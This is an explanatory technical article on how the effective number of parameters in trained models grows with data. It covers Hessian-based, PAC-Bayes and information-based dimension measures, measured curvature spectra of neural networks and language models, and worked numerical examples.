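# How the effective number of parameters in a trained model grows with data

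## Why the number of parameters a model uses depends on the amount of data

The effective dimension of a trained model is the number of independent combinations of its parameters that a given amount of data determines. Parameters, also called weights, are the numbers that training adjusts. A neural network has a fixed number of them, many billions in a large language model, but its effective dimension is usually much smaller and usually grows with the amount of data. If a model's output depends only on the sum of two weights, for example, no amount of data can determine each weight separately, so the two count as one combination.

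By 1979, statisticians were using the effective number of parameters to judge how well smooth curves fit data, according to *Rethinking Parameter Counting in Deep Models* (Maddox, Benton and Wilson, 2020). In *Bayesian interpolation*, MacKay (1992) described an "effective number of parameters determined by the data set" and credited the framework to Gull and Skilling. Maddox and colleagues apply MacKay's version to deep networks.

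### Loss, likelihood and curvature

A model with a particular setting of its weights assigns a probability to each possible output. The likelihood of that setting is the probability it gives to the data that occurred. Training adjusts the weights to reduce a number called the loss. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (Urdshals, Lau and colleagues, 2025) defines the loss for a language model as the average negative log-likelihood, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token of text, averaged over the tokens.

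The loss is an average over examples, so the difference in total log-likelihood between two settings of the weights is n times their difference in loss. Suppose one setting has a loss 0.001 lower than another. Over 100 examples, the difference in log-likelihood is 0.1, which makes the data only about 10% more probable under the better setting. Over a million examples, the difference is 1,000, which effectively rules out the worse setting. The resolution of the data, meaning the smallest difference in loss detectable with n examples, is therefore about 1/n.

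A prior is a distribution over weights that describes which settings are plausible before any data arrive. It is often a bell curve around a starting value, and the prior precision τ (one divided by the curve's variance) measures how tightly it holds the weights near that value. The posterior is the corresponding distribution after the data arrive. MacKay writes it as the likelihood times the prior, divided by a normalizing constant called the evidence. Ordinary training returns a single setting of the weights and doesn't compute a posterior, but the posterior still describes how far the weights could move from that setting before the fit became noticeably worse.

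The number of parameters a model uses depends on the curvature of the loss, which is how sharply the loss bends upward around its minimum. With many weights, the curvature is a matrix of second derivatives called the Hessian. Its eigenvectors are perpendicular directions in the space of weights, each a combination of weights, and its eigenvalues h are the curvatures along those directions. The closely related Fisher information is the curvature we would expect on average if the data came from the model itself. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, notes that the two matrices coincide at weights that reproduce the true source of the data, if the model contains such weights. Maddox and colleagues take the Hessian of a loss summed over examples, so their curvatures grow with the number of examples n. If the loss is averaged instead, h stays roughly constant and the product n·h grows.

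### Why n examples fix a parameter to about 1/√n

The simplest case is estimating one average from n measurements whose noise has standard deviation σ. The textbook chapter *Maximum Likelihood and Clustering* derives the error bar for this estimate. The log-likelihood has second derivative −n/σ² with respect to the unknown average. The log of a bell curve with standard deviation s has second derivative −1/s², and setting the two equal gives an error bar of s = σ/√n.

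The same argument applies to any direction in which the loss is approximately quadratic around its minimum. If h is the curvature in that direction and n is the number of data points, moving a distance δ from the minimum raises the average loss by ½hδ² and lowers the log-likelihood of the whole dataset by ½nhδ². That drop reaches one half, the usual threshold for one error bar, when δ = 1/√(nh). A hundred times more data therefore makes the error bar ten times smaller. If the curvature is a hundred times smaller, reaching the same precision takes a hundred times more data.

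Urdshals and colleagues derive this scale from data compression. If each weight is stored on a grid, a coarse grid makes the predictions worse, and a fine one takes more bits per weight. For an ordinary model the best spacing is about 1/√n, because n data points are not enough to justify finer distinctions. *A Geometric Formulation of Occam's Razor for Inference of Parametric Distributions* gives the underlying reason, which is that nearby parameter values produce nearly the same distribution over data, so counting them separately would count the same distribution twice. Berezniuk, Figalli and colleagues (2020), in *A scale-dependent notion of effective dimension*, base a measure on this spacing by counting the boxes of side 1/√n needed to cover the model.

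Levine expresses this precision as the share of the prior's volume that the posterior occupies. If a model has d parameters and its loss curves upward in all directions, the posterior shrinks to a ball of radius about 1/√n, so its share is proportional to n^(−d/2). The negative logarithm of that share is (d/2)·log n plus a constant, so each parameter contributes half a log n. This calculation assumes enough data to determine all d parameters, which is often not available.

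### A model with two parameters

Suppose a model predicts a number as w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and the true values include random noise of variance 1. The inputs x₁ and x₂ are unrelated and have typical sizes of 1 and 0.01. The curvature along each weight is the mean square of its input, so the two curvatures are 1 and 0.0001. The prior on each weight is centered on zero with precision 1, which means a standard deviation of 1.

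The posterior standard deviation along each direction in weight space is 1/√(nh + τ). MacKay counts the effective parameters by adding up the fraction nh/(nh + τ) for every direction. This fraction runs from 0, when the prior alone determines the position along that direction, to 1, when the data alone determine it.

| Examples | Uncertainty in w₁ | Uncertainty in w₂ | Fraction for w₁ | Fraction for w₂ | Sum |
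|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.995 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 1.00 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.50 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.99 |

The model has two parameters in both cases, but 100 examples determine only w₁ and leave w₂ almost exactly where the prior put it, while a million examples determine both. MacKay draws this kind of situation as a circle for the prior, overlaid with an ellipse for the likelihood. Along the ellipse's long axis, the likelihood barely changes, so the best estimate stays close to the prior's center in that direction.

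On familiar inputs, an error of 1 in the poorly determined weight w₂ shifts a typical prediction by 0.01, far below the noise. On a new input with x₂ equal to 1, however, the same error shifts the prediction by 1. *Sloppiness and Emergent Theories in Physics, Biology, and Beyond* (2015) argues that the predictions of scientific models in general stay reliable as long as they depend on the same well-determined combinations of parameters as the data did.

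The *Sloppiness* review describes models whose curvatures are spread over many orders of magnitude, roughly evenly on a logarithmic scale, so a ratio of 10,000 between two curvatures is plausible. Such a model has no clear gap between the parameter combinations that matter and those that don't, so where the boundary falls depends on the amount of data. Abbott and Machta (2022), in *Far from Asymptopia*, argue that for typical scientific models, reaching the limit in which all parameters count equally would require an amount of data exponential in the number of parameters.

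When data are scarce, the number of examples also limits how many parameters a model can use. In a linear model, each example constrains one combination of weights, so n examples can determine at most n combinations. Maddox and colleagues prove the matching result for the posterior. With k parameters and n examples, where n < k, the posterior is exactly as wide as the prior in k − n directions.

### Three things that "more data" can mean

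In the two-parameter model, the curvatures depend only on the inputs, so it makes little difference how one varies the amount of data, n. In a neural network, the curvatures also depend on the weights, which depend on training, so the different ways researchers vary n are not interchangeable.

One can change the size of the dataset and fit the model again. Maddox and colleagues do this with a small Bayesian network that has two hidden layers of 20 units each, drawing new samples from the posterior as the dataset grows. Each fit has its own weights and curvatures. Here "data scale" has its usual meaning, the size of the dataset. The experiment takes a lot of compute for large models because every point on the graph needs a new fit.

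It is much cheaper to leave the weights alone and change the n in a formula. Berezniuk and colleagues plot how their dimension rises with n for a small network with 55 parameters without training it at any of those sizes. The local learning coefficient, an estimate of complexity around one trained set of weights, has a similar dial. Urdshals and colleagues compute it by sampling nearby weights with the loss multiplied by nβ, where β is a setting called the inverse temperature, and a larger nβ confines the samples to weights with lower loss. A rise found this way can be close to automatic. If the curvatures stay fixed and positive, every fraction nh/(nh + τ) increases with n, whatever the network has learned. (The box-counting measure is less tidy: Berezniuk and colleagues point out that it need not increase at every n, although they expect it to over large ranges.)

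The last meaning of "amount of data" is the number of tokens processed so far in a single training run. Urdshals and colleagues measure models from Pythia, a family of language models with public checkpoints, at successive points in training. At each later checkpoint, the network has processed more text but has also taken more optimization steps, so either could explain a measure that rises during the run.

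A curve computed by increasing n at fixed weights describes how much detail the present solution holds at finer resolution. It does not establish that a network retrained on that much more data would find the same solution. Bayesian theory relates the posterior to dataset size, but real networks are trained by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the weights in small steps to reduce the loss. Levine calls it a central open question whether the geometric account that works for Bayesian prediction also predicts the solutions gradient descent selects. An argument that goes from the formula to retraining, or from retraining to a single run, therefore needs separate support for each step.

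### Some measures report half the dimension

Suppose a model has d parameters, a single best setting, and a loss that curves upward in every direction around it. The sum of MacKay's fractions, the box-counting dimension, and the Bayesian model dimensionality, which is calculated from the spread of the log-likelihood over the posterior, all approach d given enough data. The learning coefficient, which describes how fast the volume of near-optimal weights shrinks as the tolerance on the loss tightens, equals d/2. The learning capacity, which is calculated from how fast the test loss falls per added example, also comes to d/2.

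The factor of 1/2 arises because the loss is quadratic near its minimum. A loss tolerance of ε therefore permits a movement of about √ε in each direction, so the volume of acceptable weights scales as ε^(d/2), and the learning coefficient is the exponent d/2. The two-parameter model has a learning coefficient of 1 and an effective dimension approaching 2. The tutorial *DSLT 1. The RLCT Measures the Effective Dimension of Neural Networks* calls the learning coefficient the RLCT, and its worked examples double the coefficient to get a dimension, although the title doesn't mention the doubling. The symbol λ usually stands for the learning coefficient, but MacKay uses it for the quantity written n·h here.

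### Smooth growth or steps

These counts are of interest because a newly determined direction might correspond to something the network has newly learned, such as an internal structure or a capability. An internal structure is a mechanism inside the network that computes something. Levine's example is a small transformer, the type of network behind language models, trained to add whole numbers on a clock face with p hours. It learns an algorithm built from waves around the clock, and the pattern of these waves is visible in its weights. A capability is success on a task, such as correctly answering sums that were not in the training set.

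A network's structure can change without changing its test score, so detecting a structural change is not enough to predict a capability. Levine reports that networks trained on the multiplication tables of finite groups use different algebraic components from one random start to the next, and that networks with equally low training loss can behave differently on unfamiliar inputs.

If the curvatures are fixed, the effective dimension grows smoothly with data. Even a single direction's contribution increases gradually. The fraction for w₂ rises from 0.1 to 0.9 between about 1,100 and 90,000 examples, an 81-fold range. An abrupt step would require the curvatures to change, for instance because a network retrained on slightly more data learns a different mechanism.

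In the two-parameter model, a hundred examples are enough to predict when w₂ will reach the halfway mark, even though they provide almost no information about w₂ itself. If the inputs follow a bell curve, a hundred of them give an estimate of the mean square of x₂ to within about 14%. Combined with the prior precision, this estimate places the halfway mark near 10,000 examples. The prediction works because the weak curvature is already measurable and will not change. Neither condition is guaranteed in a network, where a mechanism that has not yet formed may leave no measurable curvature at the current weights.

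## Theory: dimension from the curvature of the loss

MacKay counts effective parameters by summing the fraction nhᵢ/(nhᵢ + τ) over directions i. As the weights move a distance δ from the minimum along direction i, the likelihood of the whole dataset falls off as exp(−½nhᵢδ²), a bell curve with precision nhᵢ. The prior is a bell curve with precision τ. Multiplying the two gives the posterior, up to a constant. Precisions add when bell curves are multiplied, so the posterior has precision nhᵢ + τ in that direction, and the fraction is the likelihood's share of that total.

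The variance in that direction was 1/τ before the data arrived and is 1/(nhᵢ + τ) afterward, so the data have removed this share of it:

1 − τ/(nhᵢ + τ) = nhᵢ/(nhᵢ + τ)

The sum of these shares over all directions is the Hessian effective dimension. Maddox and colleagues connect it to posterior contraction, which they define as the total variance of the prior minus that of the posterior. In linear regression, the contraction equals the effective dimension times the prior variance. They trace the first Bayesian use of this measure to a 1989 paper by Gull on reconstructing images.

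In each direction, the posterior's center is a weighted average of the best-fitting value and the prior's center, and the same fraction, nhᵢ/(nhᵢ + τ), is the weight on the best-fitting value. In a direction that counts as 0.9 of a parameter, the posterior's center is 90% of the way from the prior's center to the best-fitting value.

For a linear model with Gaussian noise, this calculation is exact. For a neural network, it is the Laplace approximation, which replaces the true posterior with a Gaussian matched to the curvature at one setting of the weights. It ignores any feature of the loss surface that the curvature at that point doesn't capture.

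### A hard count from generalization bounds

A different way to count directions comes from PAC-Bayes bounds, which are guarantees about performance on new data. Such a bound applies to a distribution Q over weights, so it concerns the average error of networks drawn from Q. Chen, Chang and Chaudhari (2023), in *Learning Capacity*, give a simplified version, which holds with high probability over the draw of the training set:

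average error on new data ≤ average error on training data + KL(Q, prior)/n

KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far Q departs from a prior chosen before seeing the data. We can choose Q to make the right-hand side small. A wide Q stays close to the prior, but in a sharply curved direction it includes many parameter settings with high loss, which raises the training error. The best Q is therefore narrow in sharply curved directions and about as wide as the prior in flat ones, which then add almost nothing to the divergence.

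Chen and colleagues report that Yang and coauthors worked this out in 2022 for Gaussian priors and Gaussian Q. Yang and coauthors proposed an effective dimension, p, equal to the number of directions whose curvature is at least τ/(2(n − 1)) in absolute value. Their bound is of order p/n + √(p/n), so it depends on the ratio of p to the number of examples, n, rather than on the full parameter count. For small networks trained on handwritten digits, the bound was tight enough to be informative.

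At the threshold, nhᵢ is about τ/2, so the fraction nhᵢ/(nhᵢ + τ) is about one third. The hard count in effect rounds fractions above one third up to one and smaller fractions down to zero.

Both counts equal the degrees of freedom of a linear regression method. Degrees of freedom measure how flexible a fit is by adding up, over all examples, the rate at which each fitted value changes with its own observed output. Ordinary regression on d independent inputs has exactly d. Ridge regression minimizes the squared errors plus τ times the sum of squared weights. With the noise variance taken to be 1, its degrees of freedom are the sum of nhᵢ/(nhᵢ + τ), which is the Hessian effective dimension. The hard count is the degrees of freedom of a cruder method that fits the directions above the threshold with no penalty and drops the rest.

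Banerjee (2025) shows in *Bayesian Effective Dimension from Information Growth* that, as the prior widens relative to the noise, the information the data give about the parameters grows at a rate equal to the ridge degrees of freedom.

### How the spectrum sets the growth law

If the curvatures stay fixed, the way they decay determines how the dimension grows. When the directions are numbered in order of decreasing curvature, direction i reaches a fraction of 0.5 when hᵢ = τ/n. If the curvatures follow a power law, hᵢ = i^(−a), the directions above 0.5 are those with i below (n/τ)^(1/a). If they decay exponentially, hᵢ = exp(−bi), the cutoff is (1/b)·log(n/τ).

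The full sum of fractions follows the same laws. For a power law with a greater than 1 and many directions, replacing the sum with an integral gives the number past halfway multiplied by (π/a)/sin(π/a). That factor is π/2 when a = 2, so the spectrum hᵢ = 1/i² gives about (π/2)·√n when τ = 1. For the exponential spectrum, the integral gives (1/b)·log(1 + n/τ). With τ = 1, the numbers are:

| Curvatures | Measure | n = 10,000 | n = 1,000,000 |
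|---|---|---|---|
| 1/i² | Hessian effective dimension | 157 | 1,570 |
| 1/i² | Hard count | 141 | 1,414 |
| exp(−0.1i) | Hessian effective dimension | 92 | 138 |
| exp(−0.1i) | Hard count | 99 | 145 |

A hundred times more data multiplies the dimension by 10 in the power-law case, but in the exponential case it adds 46, or 23 for each tenfold increase in data. The scientific models that the *Sloppiness* review describes gain dimensions very slowly because their spectra are exponential, meaning that the curvatures are evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale.

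In the power-law case, partly determined directions contribute much of the total. At n = 10,000, exactly 100 directions of the 1/i² spectrum are at least half determined, and they contribute only about 78 of the total of 157. The rest comes from a long tail of directions that are less than half determined.

The dimension depends on the amount of data and the prior precision only through their ratio, n/τ. A prior with four times the precision therefore has the same effect as a quarter of the data: it halves the dimension for the 1/i² spectrum and lowers it by about 14 for the exponential one. The size of the dimension thus depends on the choice of prior, which the data do not determine, but the exponent 1/a is the same for any prior precision.

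When a is 1 or less, the integral diverges. There are then so many weak directions that their small fractions make up most of the sum, which therefore depends on the total number of directions, d. For hᵢ = 1/i and τ = 1, the sum is about n·log(1 + d/n), which grows almost in proportion to n until n approaches d.

### Measured spectra

The Hessian of a model with 150 million parameters has more than 10¹⁶ entries, far too many to store. Researchers instead use the Lanczos algorithm, which only needs to multiply the Hessian by a series of vectors. It finds the largest curvatures first and takes many more steps to find the small ones.

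In small image classifiers, the large curvatures fall with rank as a power law with an exponent close to 1. Xie, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *On the Power-Law Hessian Spectrums in Deep Learning*, plotted the 6,000 largest Hessian eigenvalues of LeNet, a small convolutional network, against their rank. Apart from about ten outliers at the top, the points fell near a straight line on logarithmic axes. The fitted exponents on four image datasets ranged from 1.01 to 1.10. A statistical test, applied mainly to the top thousand or so eigenvalues, rejected the power law for randomly initialized networks but not for trained ones. Slides by Papyan also show a power-law tail for the image classifier VGG11, measured on a network of 30 million parameters. *Correlating Cross-Iteration Noise for DP-SGD using Model Curvature* (2025) reports the same tendency in models small enough to compute every eigenvalue.

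The transformers that have been measured closely look similar. Tang, Gu and colleagues (2025) found power-law spectra in large language models in *Investigating the Overlooked Hessian Structure*. Meterez, Nair and colleagues (2026) made the most detailed measurement in *A Defense of the Quadratic Model*. They trained a language model with 150 million parameters on 3 billion tokens and followed its spectrum far into the tail. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026), which builds on their work to study corrupted training data, reports that their exponent was about 0.96 and calculates that the measured range covers roughly the top 3 million directions, or 2% of the total.

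If the exponent is about 1, the effective dimension grows much faster with data than in the 1/i² example. Suppose the curvatures are proportional to 1/i across all 150 million directions. When nh₁/τ, the strength of the data relative to the prior in the top direction, is 10,000, the effective dimension is about 96,000. A hundred times more data raises it to about 5 million, a 52-fold increase, compared with 10-fold for 1/i².

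These numbers depend heavily on directions that nobody has measured. Directions beyond the top 2% would contribute about 40% of the total at the smaller data size and about 70% at the larger. With a 1/i spectrum, the top thousand eigenvalues would account for only about 950 of the 96,000, so the common shortcut of computing only the leading eigenvalues would miss almost all of the total. Maddox and colleagues use this shortcut on the grounds that the remaining eigenvalues are close to zero and contribute little.

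A single power law also may not hold down to the smallest curvatures. *A Solvable Theory* estimates these separately, in a similar transformer with 168 million parameters, and finds that the share of directions with curvature below x shrinks roughly as x^0.33 as x approaches zero. If that is right, the share of directions still undetermined eventually falls as n^(−0.33), so halving it takes about eight times as much data. The effective number of parameters would rise almost linearly at first and then level off slowly toward the total parameter count. The estimate is tentative because the paper marks part of the relevant range as numerically unreliable. It also uses curvatures adjusted for the step sizes of Adam, a standard training algorithm, although the paper argues that the exponent is the same without the adjustment.

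The evidence is thinner for larger models. *Importance-Guided Basis Selection for Low-Rank Decomposition of Large Language Models* (2026) found that the curvatures of the language model Llama 2-7B, fine-tuned on mathematics, mostly stay below a power-law envelope, but this doesn't determine the exponent. The calculation also ignored interactions between layers and used a restricted set of coordinates. *HessFormer* (2025) describes software that estimates hundreds of leading eigenvalues for a 70-billion-parameter model, too few to support a growth law. A power law can also hold over only a limited range. *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable* (2026) found one only between ranks 2 and 80 in a matrix derived from the output layer of language models, and its version of the 1/a law applies only to the matching range of resolutions.

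Negative curvature becomes a problem at the largest scale. *Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale* (2026) estimated the spectrum of OpenAI's 120-billion-parameter open-weight model on Wikipedia text, using only 10 Lanczos steps, and found very large negative eigenvalues. In those directions the model is not at a minimum for that text, and the Gaussian posterior doesn't exist if nhᵢ + τ is negative. Researchers can avoid this by using the Gauss–Newton matrix, which leaves out the part of the Hessian that comes from the network's nonlinearity and never has negative eigenvalues. The exponent of 0.96 comes from this matrix.

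Some researchers describe the spectrum as a large cluster near zero plus a few outliers. Arjevani (2026), in *Eigenvalues of the Hessian in Deep Learning*, explains the clusters as remnants of symmetry. Small changes to the architecture or the data can give many directions exactly the same curvature, and undoing those changes splits the equal curvatures into clusters and outliers. The analysis extends to transformers. A tight cluster would make the effective dimension rise faster around one data size, because the fractions its directions contribute would all reach one half at about that size. The rise would still be gradual, because each fraction rises gradually.

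### Rescaling the weights

Many networks use ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Multiplying a unit's incoming weights by 10 and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 leaves the network's output unchanged but changes the curvature of the loss.

A network with one such unit, with incoming weight u and outgoing weight v, predicts uvx when the inputs x are positive. If x has a mean square of 0.0001, the noise has variance 1, and the correct value of uv is 1, the only nonzero curvature is 0.0001·(u² + v²). This is 0.0002 when u = v = 1 and about 0.01 when u = 10 and v = 0.1. The two networks compute the same function, but at n = 1,000 and τ = 1 the effective dimension is 0.17 for the first and 0.91 for the second.

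Maddox and colleagues acknowledge the problem, so they compare only models with the same parameterization. This is reasonable for networks trained by the same recipe, which tend to have weights of similar sizes. But this restriction does not rule out the example, where both networks have the same architecture and someone has rescaled one by hand.

The prior offers a better defense. If it is centered on zero with precision 1, its density at the setting (10, 0.1) is about e⁴⁹ times lower than at (1, 1), so the posterior puts almost no probability near (10, 0.1). Weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, has a similar effect in ordinary training. Alternatively, one can treat the rescaling as a change of units and convert the prior along with the weights, which leaves the comparison between data and prior unchanged. Banerjee proves more generally that no one-to-one change of coordinates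 alters his information-based dimension. Either way, the measure depends on both the network and the prior, so anyone who uses it has to justify the prior.

Rescaling the parameters also affects the growth law less than it affects the count. *A Solvable Theory* shows that if each coordinate is stretched or shrunk by a bounded factor, the eigenvalue at each rank also changes by a bounded factor. For a power-law spectrum with a above 1, this can change the constant in front of n^(1/a) but not the exponent. Consistent with this, the paper reports that Meterez and colleagues measured the same exponent with and without Adam's rescaling of the weights.

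### Retraining moves the spectrum

The growth laws assume that the curvatures stay fixed as n increases, but retraining a neural network on more data changes them. If a hundredfold increase in data also cut every curvature in the 1/i² spectrum to a quarter, the dimension would rise from 157 to about 785, half the value given by the fixed-spectrum formula.

Experiments show directly that the spectrum changes with the amount of training data. Xie and colleagues trained LeNet on different numbers of handwritten digits and measured each network's curvatures on the same test set. Networks trained on very little data had several sharp directions, much like networks with too few parameters, for which the power law fails. The training procedure also affects the spectrum. The power law held with 640 examples per training step but not with 768. Meterez and colleagues also found that their language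 model's spectrum depends on the number of examples per step and on how long training has run.

The learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, can also affect the largest curvatures. *Does LLM Pre-Training Typically Occur at the Edge of Stability?*, by Cai, Huang and colleagues, cites the finding that when each step uses the whole dataset, the largest curvature tends to settle near 2 divided by the learning rate. Halving the learning rate would then double that curvature with no change in the data. The effect on the dimension is small, because a direction with such high curvature already adds nearly 1 to it.

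One reply is that the formula requires only that the spectrum keep its shape. The exponent stayed near 1 across the four image datasets, and the power law held for a range of training algorithms. If the exponent is stable and the curvatures all grow or shrink together by a limited factor, a power law with exponent a above 1 keeps its n^(1/a) growth. The failures with small datasets and large training steps show that the shape does not always persist.

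Another reply is that the spectrum changes slowly enough for short forecasts. Meterez and colleagues approximated their model and its loss around intermediate checkpoints and predicted training over windows of up to 10% of the run. However, Cai and colleagues identify a way such approximations fail in language-model training at any learning rate. Even the successful forecasts cover further steps in one run, not retraining on a larger dataset, so there is little support for extrapolating from one spectrum to a hundred times more data. Recomputing the spectrum after each retraining is safer.

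### Directions that are flat only at second order

A direction can have zero curvature and still affect the fit. Suppose the loss rises as w⁴ along some direction. The second derivative at w = 0 is zero, so the direction adds nothing to the Hessian effective dimension at any n. Yet 10,000 examples reduce the standard deviation of w from 1 under the prior to about 0.06 under the posterior, so the data determine this parameter quite well.

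The Laplace approximation causes this error, so one remedy is to return to the definition based on variance. In this example, the data remove about 0.997 of the prior variance, which correctly marks the direction as determined. Computing this fraction requires samples from the actual posterior, which is much harder than computing eigenvalues at a single point. The learning coefficient instead uses the volume of low-loss weights, which reflects fourth-order and higher terms as well as curvature.

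## Theory: dimension from information gained

Information-based measures depend on the whole posterior rather than the curvature at one point, so they capture how much the data constrain a weight whatever the shape of the loss. For example, they can count a direction along which the loss rises as w⁴, which the Hessian effective dimension misses because the curvature is zero at w = 0.

### Counting directions with a variance

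The Kullback–Leibler divergence of the posterior from the prior measures the total information gained from the data. It is roughly the logarithm of the factor by which the data shrank the plausible volume of weights, so it doesn't show how many directions the data narrowed. Narrowing one parameter 10,000-fold shrinks the volume by the same factor as narrowing two parameters 100-fold each, and the divergence is about 9.2 nats in both cases.

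Handley and Lemos (2019), in *Quantifying dimensionality*, count the directions that the data constrain using the Bayesian model dimensionality, which is twice the variance of the log-likelihood over the posterior. Suppose n examples determine a direction well, with curvature h per example. A weight drawn from the posterior differs from its best-fitting value by z/√(nh), where z follows a standard normal distribution. The log-likelihood is therefore ½nh·z²/(nh) = ½z² below its maximum. Because n and h cancel, this drop doesn't depend on how tightly the data constrain the weight. The variance of ½z² is ½, so the direction adds 1 to the dimensionality. A direction that the data don't constrain adds 0, because moving along it leaves the log-likelihood unchanged.

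In the w⁴ example, the log-likelihood falls by nw⁴. The variance of this drop over the posterior is ¼, so the direction counts as half a parameter instead of zero.

Each well-determined direction counts as 1 when the posterior is Gaussian, but other shapes can give other values. For a single parameter with a wide, flat prior, Handley and Lemos calculate a dimensionality of 2 for a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails than a Gaussian, and 6.6 for a Cauchy distribution, whose tails are heavier still. A flat-topped posterior counts as 0 however narrow it is, because the log-likelihood is constant across it.

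The variance also has a physical interpretation. Suppose we multiply the log-likelihood by an inverse temperature β, as researchers do when they estimate the local learning coefficient. Raising β by 1% has the same effect on the posterior as adding 1% more data of the same kind. At β = 1, the average log-likelihood rises with β at a rate equal to the variance of the log-likelihood, which is half the Bayesian model dimensionality. If we treat the negative log-likelihood as an energy, this rate is a heat capacity, which in physics is proportional to the number of active degrees of freedom.

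Cosmologists use the measure because their models include many parameters that describe instruments and foregrounds, and it is not obvious how many of them the data constrain. Handley and Lemos found a dimensionality of 15.8 for a 21-parameter analysis of the Planck satellite's map of the early universe, and 14.0 for a 26-parameter analysis of the Dark Energy Survey. For a six-parameter analysis of SH0ES, which measures how fast the nearby universe is expanding, they found 0.93, close to the expected value of one because SH0ES constrains only the expansion rate.

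The number of parameters that two datasets both constrain is the sum of their dimensionalities minus the dimensionality of the combined dataset. For Planck and the Dark Energy Survey, this number is 4.0, out of the six cosmological parameters they share. This agrees with what physicists would expect, because the Dark Energy Survey leaves one of the six unconstrained and constrains little more than one combination of two others.

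Ong and Handley (2025), in *unimpeded*, use the number of shared dimensions to describe disagreements between experiments. They find 1.6 ± 0.5 for SH0ES and Planck and 4.9 ± 0.8 for the Dark Energy Survey and Planck, and conclude that the first pair disagree about little besides the expansion rate while the second disagree more broadly. Handley and Lemos had found 0.8 and 4.0 with an earlier release of the Planck data, so the counts are reliable only to within about one dimension.

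### An older count that can turn negative

In 2002, Spiegelhalter and colleagues proposed an effective number of parameters based on the deviance, which is −2 times the log-likelihood. *Information criteria for astrophysical model selection* describes this number as "the mean of the deviance, minus the deviance of the mean," which is the deviance averaged over the posterior minus the deviance at the average weights.

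In a quadratic model, the difference in each direction is nh times the posterior variance, or nh/(nh + τ). Summing over directions gives the Hessian effective dimension. *Bayesian comparison of latent variable models* (2018) describes this count as the fraction of the information about the parameters that comes from the likelihood rather than the prior.

The method fails when the average weights are implausible. Suppose a model predicts w² and fits the data best when w² = 1. The posterior has equal peaks near w = 1 and w = −1, so the average weight is 0, and the model predicts 0 there. With 100 examples and noise of variance 1, the deviance at w = 0 is about 100 above its minimum, while the average deviance is only about 1 above it, so the method gives a parameter count of about −99. The Bayesian model dimensionality is about 1, because it does not use the average weights.

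Xiao and Rabe-Hesketh (2026), in *A Parameterization-Invariant DIC*, trace negative parameter counts in two common kinds of statistical model to different parameter settings that give the same likelihood. The sampler switches between these settings, which makes the average of the sampled parameters meaningless, so they recommend a criterion that doesn't use it. Neural networks also have equivalent settings, since swapping two hidden units along with their connections leaves the output unchanged.

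The failure can also occur with a single peak. For the SH0ES data, Handley and Lemos got −40 when they evaluated Spiegelhalter's count at the average parameters, but 0.96 when they used the best-fitting parameters. The data constrain only one combination of the six parameters, the expansion rate. The prior mostly determines the average of each parameter, so the averages imply an expansion rate that fits the data badly.

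The variance has drawbacks too. *Understanding predictive information criteria for Bayesian models* (2013) presents both counts. Handley and Lemos acknowledge that earlier statisticians considered the variance less numerically stable, but found it more stable in cosmology. *Toward a robust inference method for the galaxy bispectrum* (2019) warns that the variance gives meaningful estimates only when the prior carries little information.

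The variance-based count depends on how far the best-fitting value lies from the prior's center. Let g = nh/(nh + τ). If the two coincide, the log-likelihood of a posterior draw is ½gz² below its maximum, where z is standard normal, so the direction counts as g². A half-determined direction then adds 0.25, whereas Spiegelhalter's count gives it 0.5 wherever the best-fitting value lies. If the two differ, the posterior is centered where the likelihood slopes, which increases the variance of the log-likelihood. When the true weights are a random draw from the prior, the average contribution is g(2 − g), or 0.75 for a half-determined direction.

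### Information in units of log n

Banerjee defines the effective dimension as 2I/log n, where n is the number of data points and I is the mutual information between parameters and data. This mutual information is the divergence of the posterior from the prior, averaged over the datasets that the model and prior could generate. Banerjee uses this scaling because each parameter in an ordinary model contributes about ½ log n to I. If such a model has d parameters and a fixed prior, its effective dimension approaches d as n grows.

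The measure approaches the number of parameters slowly. In a linear model with Gaussian noise, each direction adds log(1 + nh/τ) to 2I. For the two-parameter model with curvatures of 1 and 0.0001, the measure is 1.08 at 10,000 examples and 1.33 at a million, while the Hessian effective dimension is 1.50 and 1.99 at the same sizes. The first 10,000 examples provide almost no information about the weak direction, so the measure falls short of 2 by an amount that shrinks only in proportion to 1/log n. Reaching 1.9 would take about 10⁴⁰ examples.

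If the curvatures are fixed, Banerjee's result on ridge degrees of freedom means that the Hessian effective dimension is the slope of 2I plotted against log n, because the derivative of log(1 + nh/τ) with respect to log n is nh/(nh + τ). At 10,000 examples, the two-parameter model has a Hessian effective dimension of 1.5, so adding 1% more data raises 2I by about 0.015.

2I is therefore the Hessian effective dimension accumulated over all smaller amounts of data. Once a direction is fully determined, it contributes a constant 1 to the Hessian effective dimension but keeps adding to 2I as its error bar shrinks.

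Banerjee derives the growth laws from how the number of directions with curvature above a threshold grows as the threshold falls. If the curvatures follow the power law i^(−a) with a > 1, then 2I grows as n^(1/a) and the effective dimension as n^(1/a)/log n. If the curvatures decay exponentially, 2I grows as (log n)² and the effective dimension as log n. These dimension laws match those for the Hessian effective dimension, except for the division by log n in the power-law case and a factor of one half in the exponential case.

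The measure is very sensitive to the prior. For one parameter with curvature 1 and a prior variance of 10,000, 2I at 10,000 examples is log(1 + 10⁸), or 18.4. Dividing by log n gives 2.0, so the single parameter counts as two. The value falls to 1.67 at a million examples and continues toward 1 as n grows. The Hessian effective dimension is 1.00 throughout. If the prior variance grows as n^γ, d parameters count as d(1 + γ).

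Banerjee accepts this and treats the prior as part of what the measure describes. Because of the prior, the dimension can exceed the number of parameters, and it can fall as data are added even though I never falls. In practice, I cannot be observed from one training set because it is an average over hypothetical datasets. Banerjee leaves the estimation problem open, and for a large network the measure remains theoretical.

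### When more data keep adding parameters

The idea of inferring a dimension from how information grows goes back at least to *Predictability, complexity and learning* (Bialek, Nemenman and Tishby, 2001). The paper studies predictive information, the mutual information between the past and future of a data stream. If the stream consists of independent examples governed by fixed but unknown parameters, an endless future would reveal everything about the parameters that data can reveal. The information that n examples give about this future therefore equals the information they give about the parameters, which is Banerjee's I.

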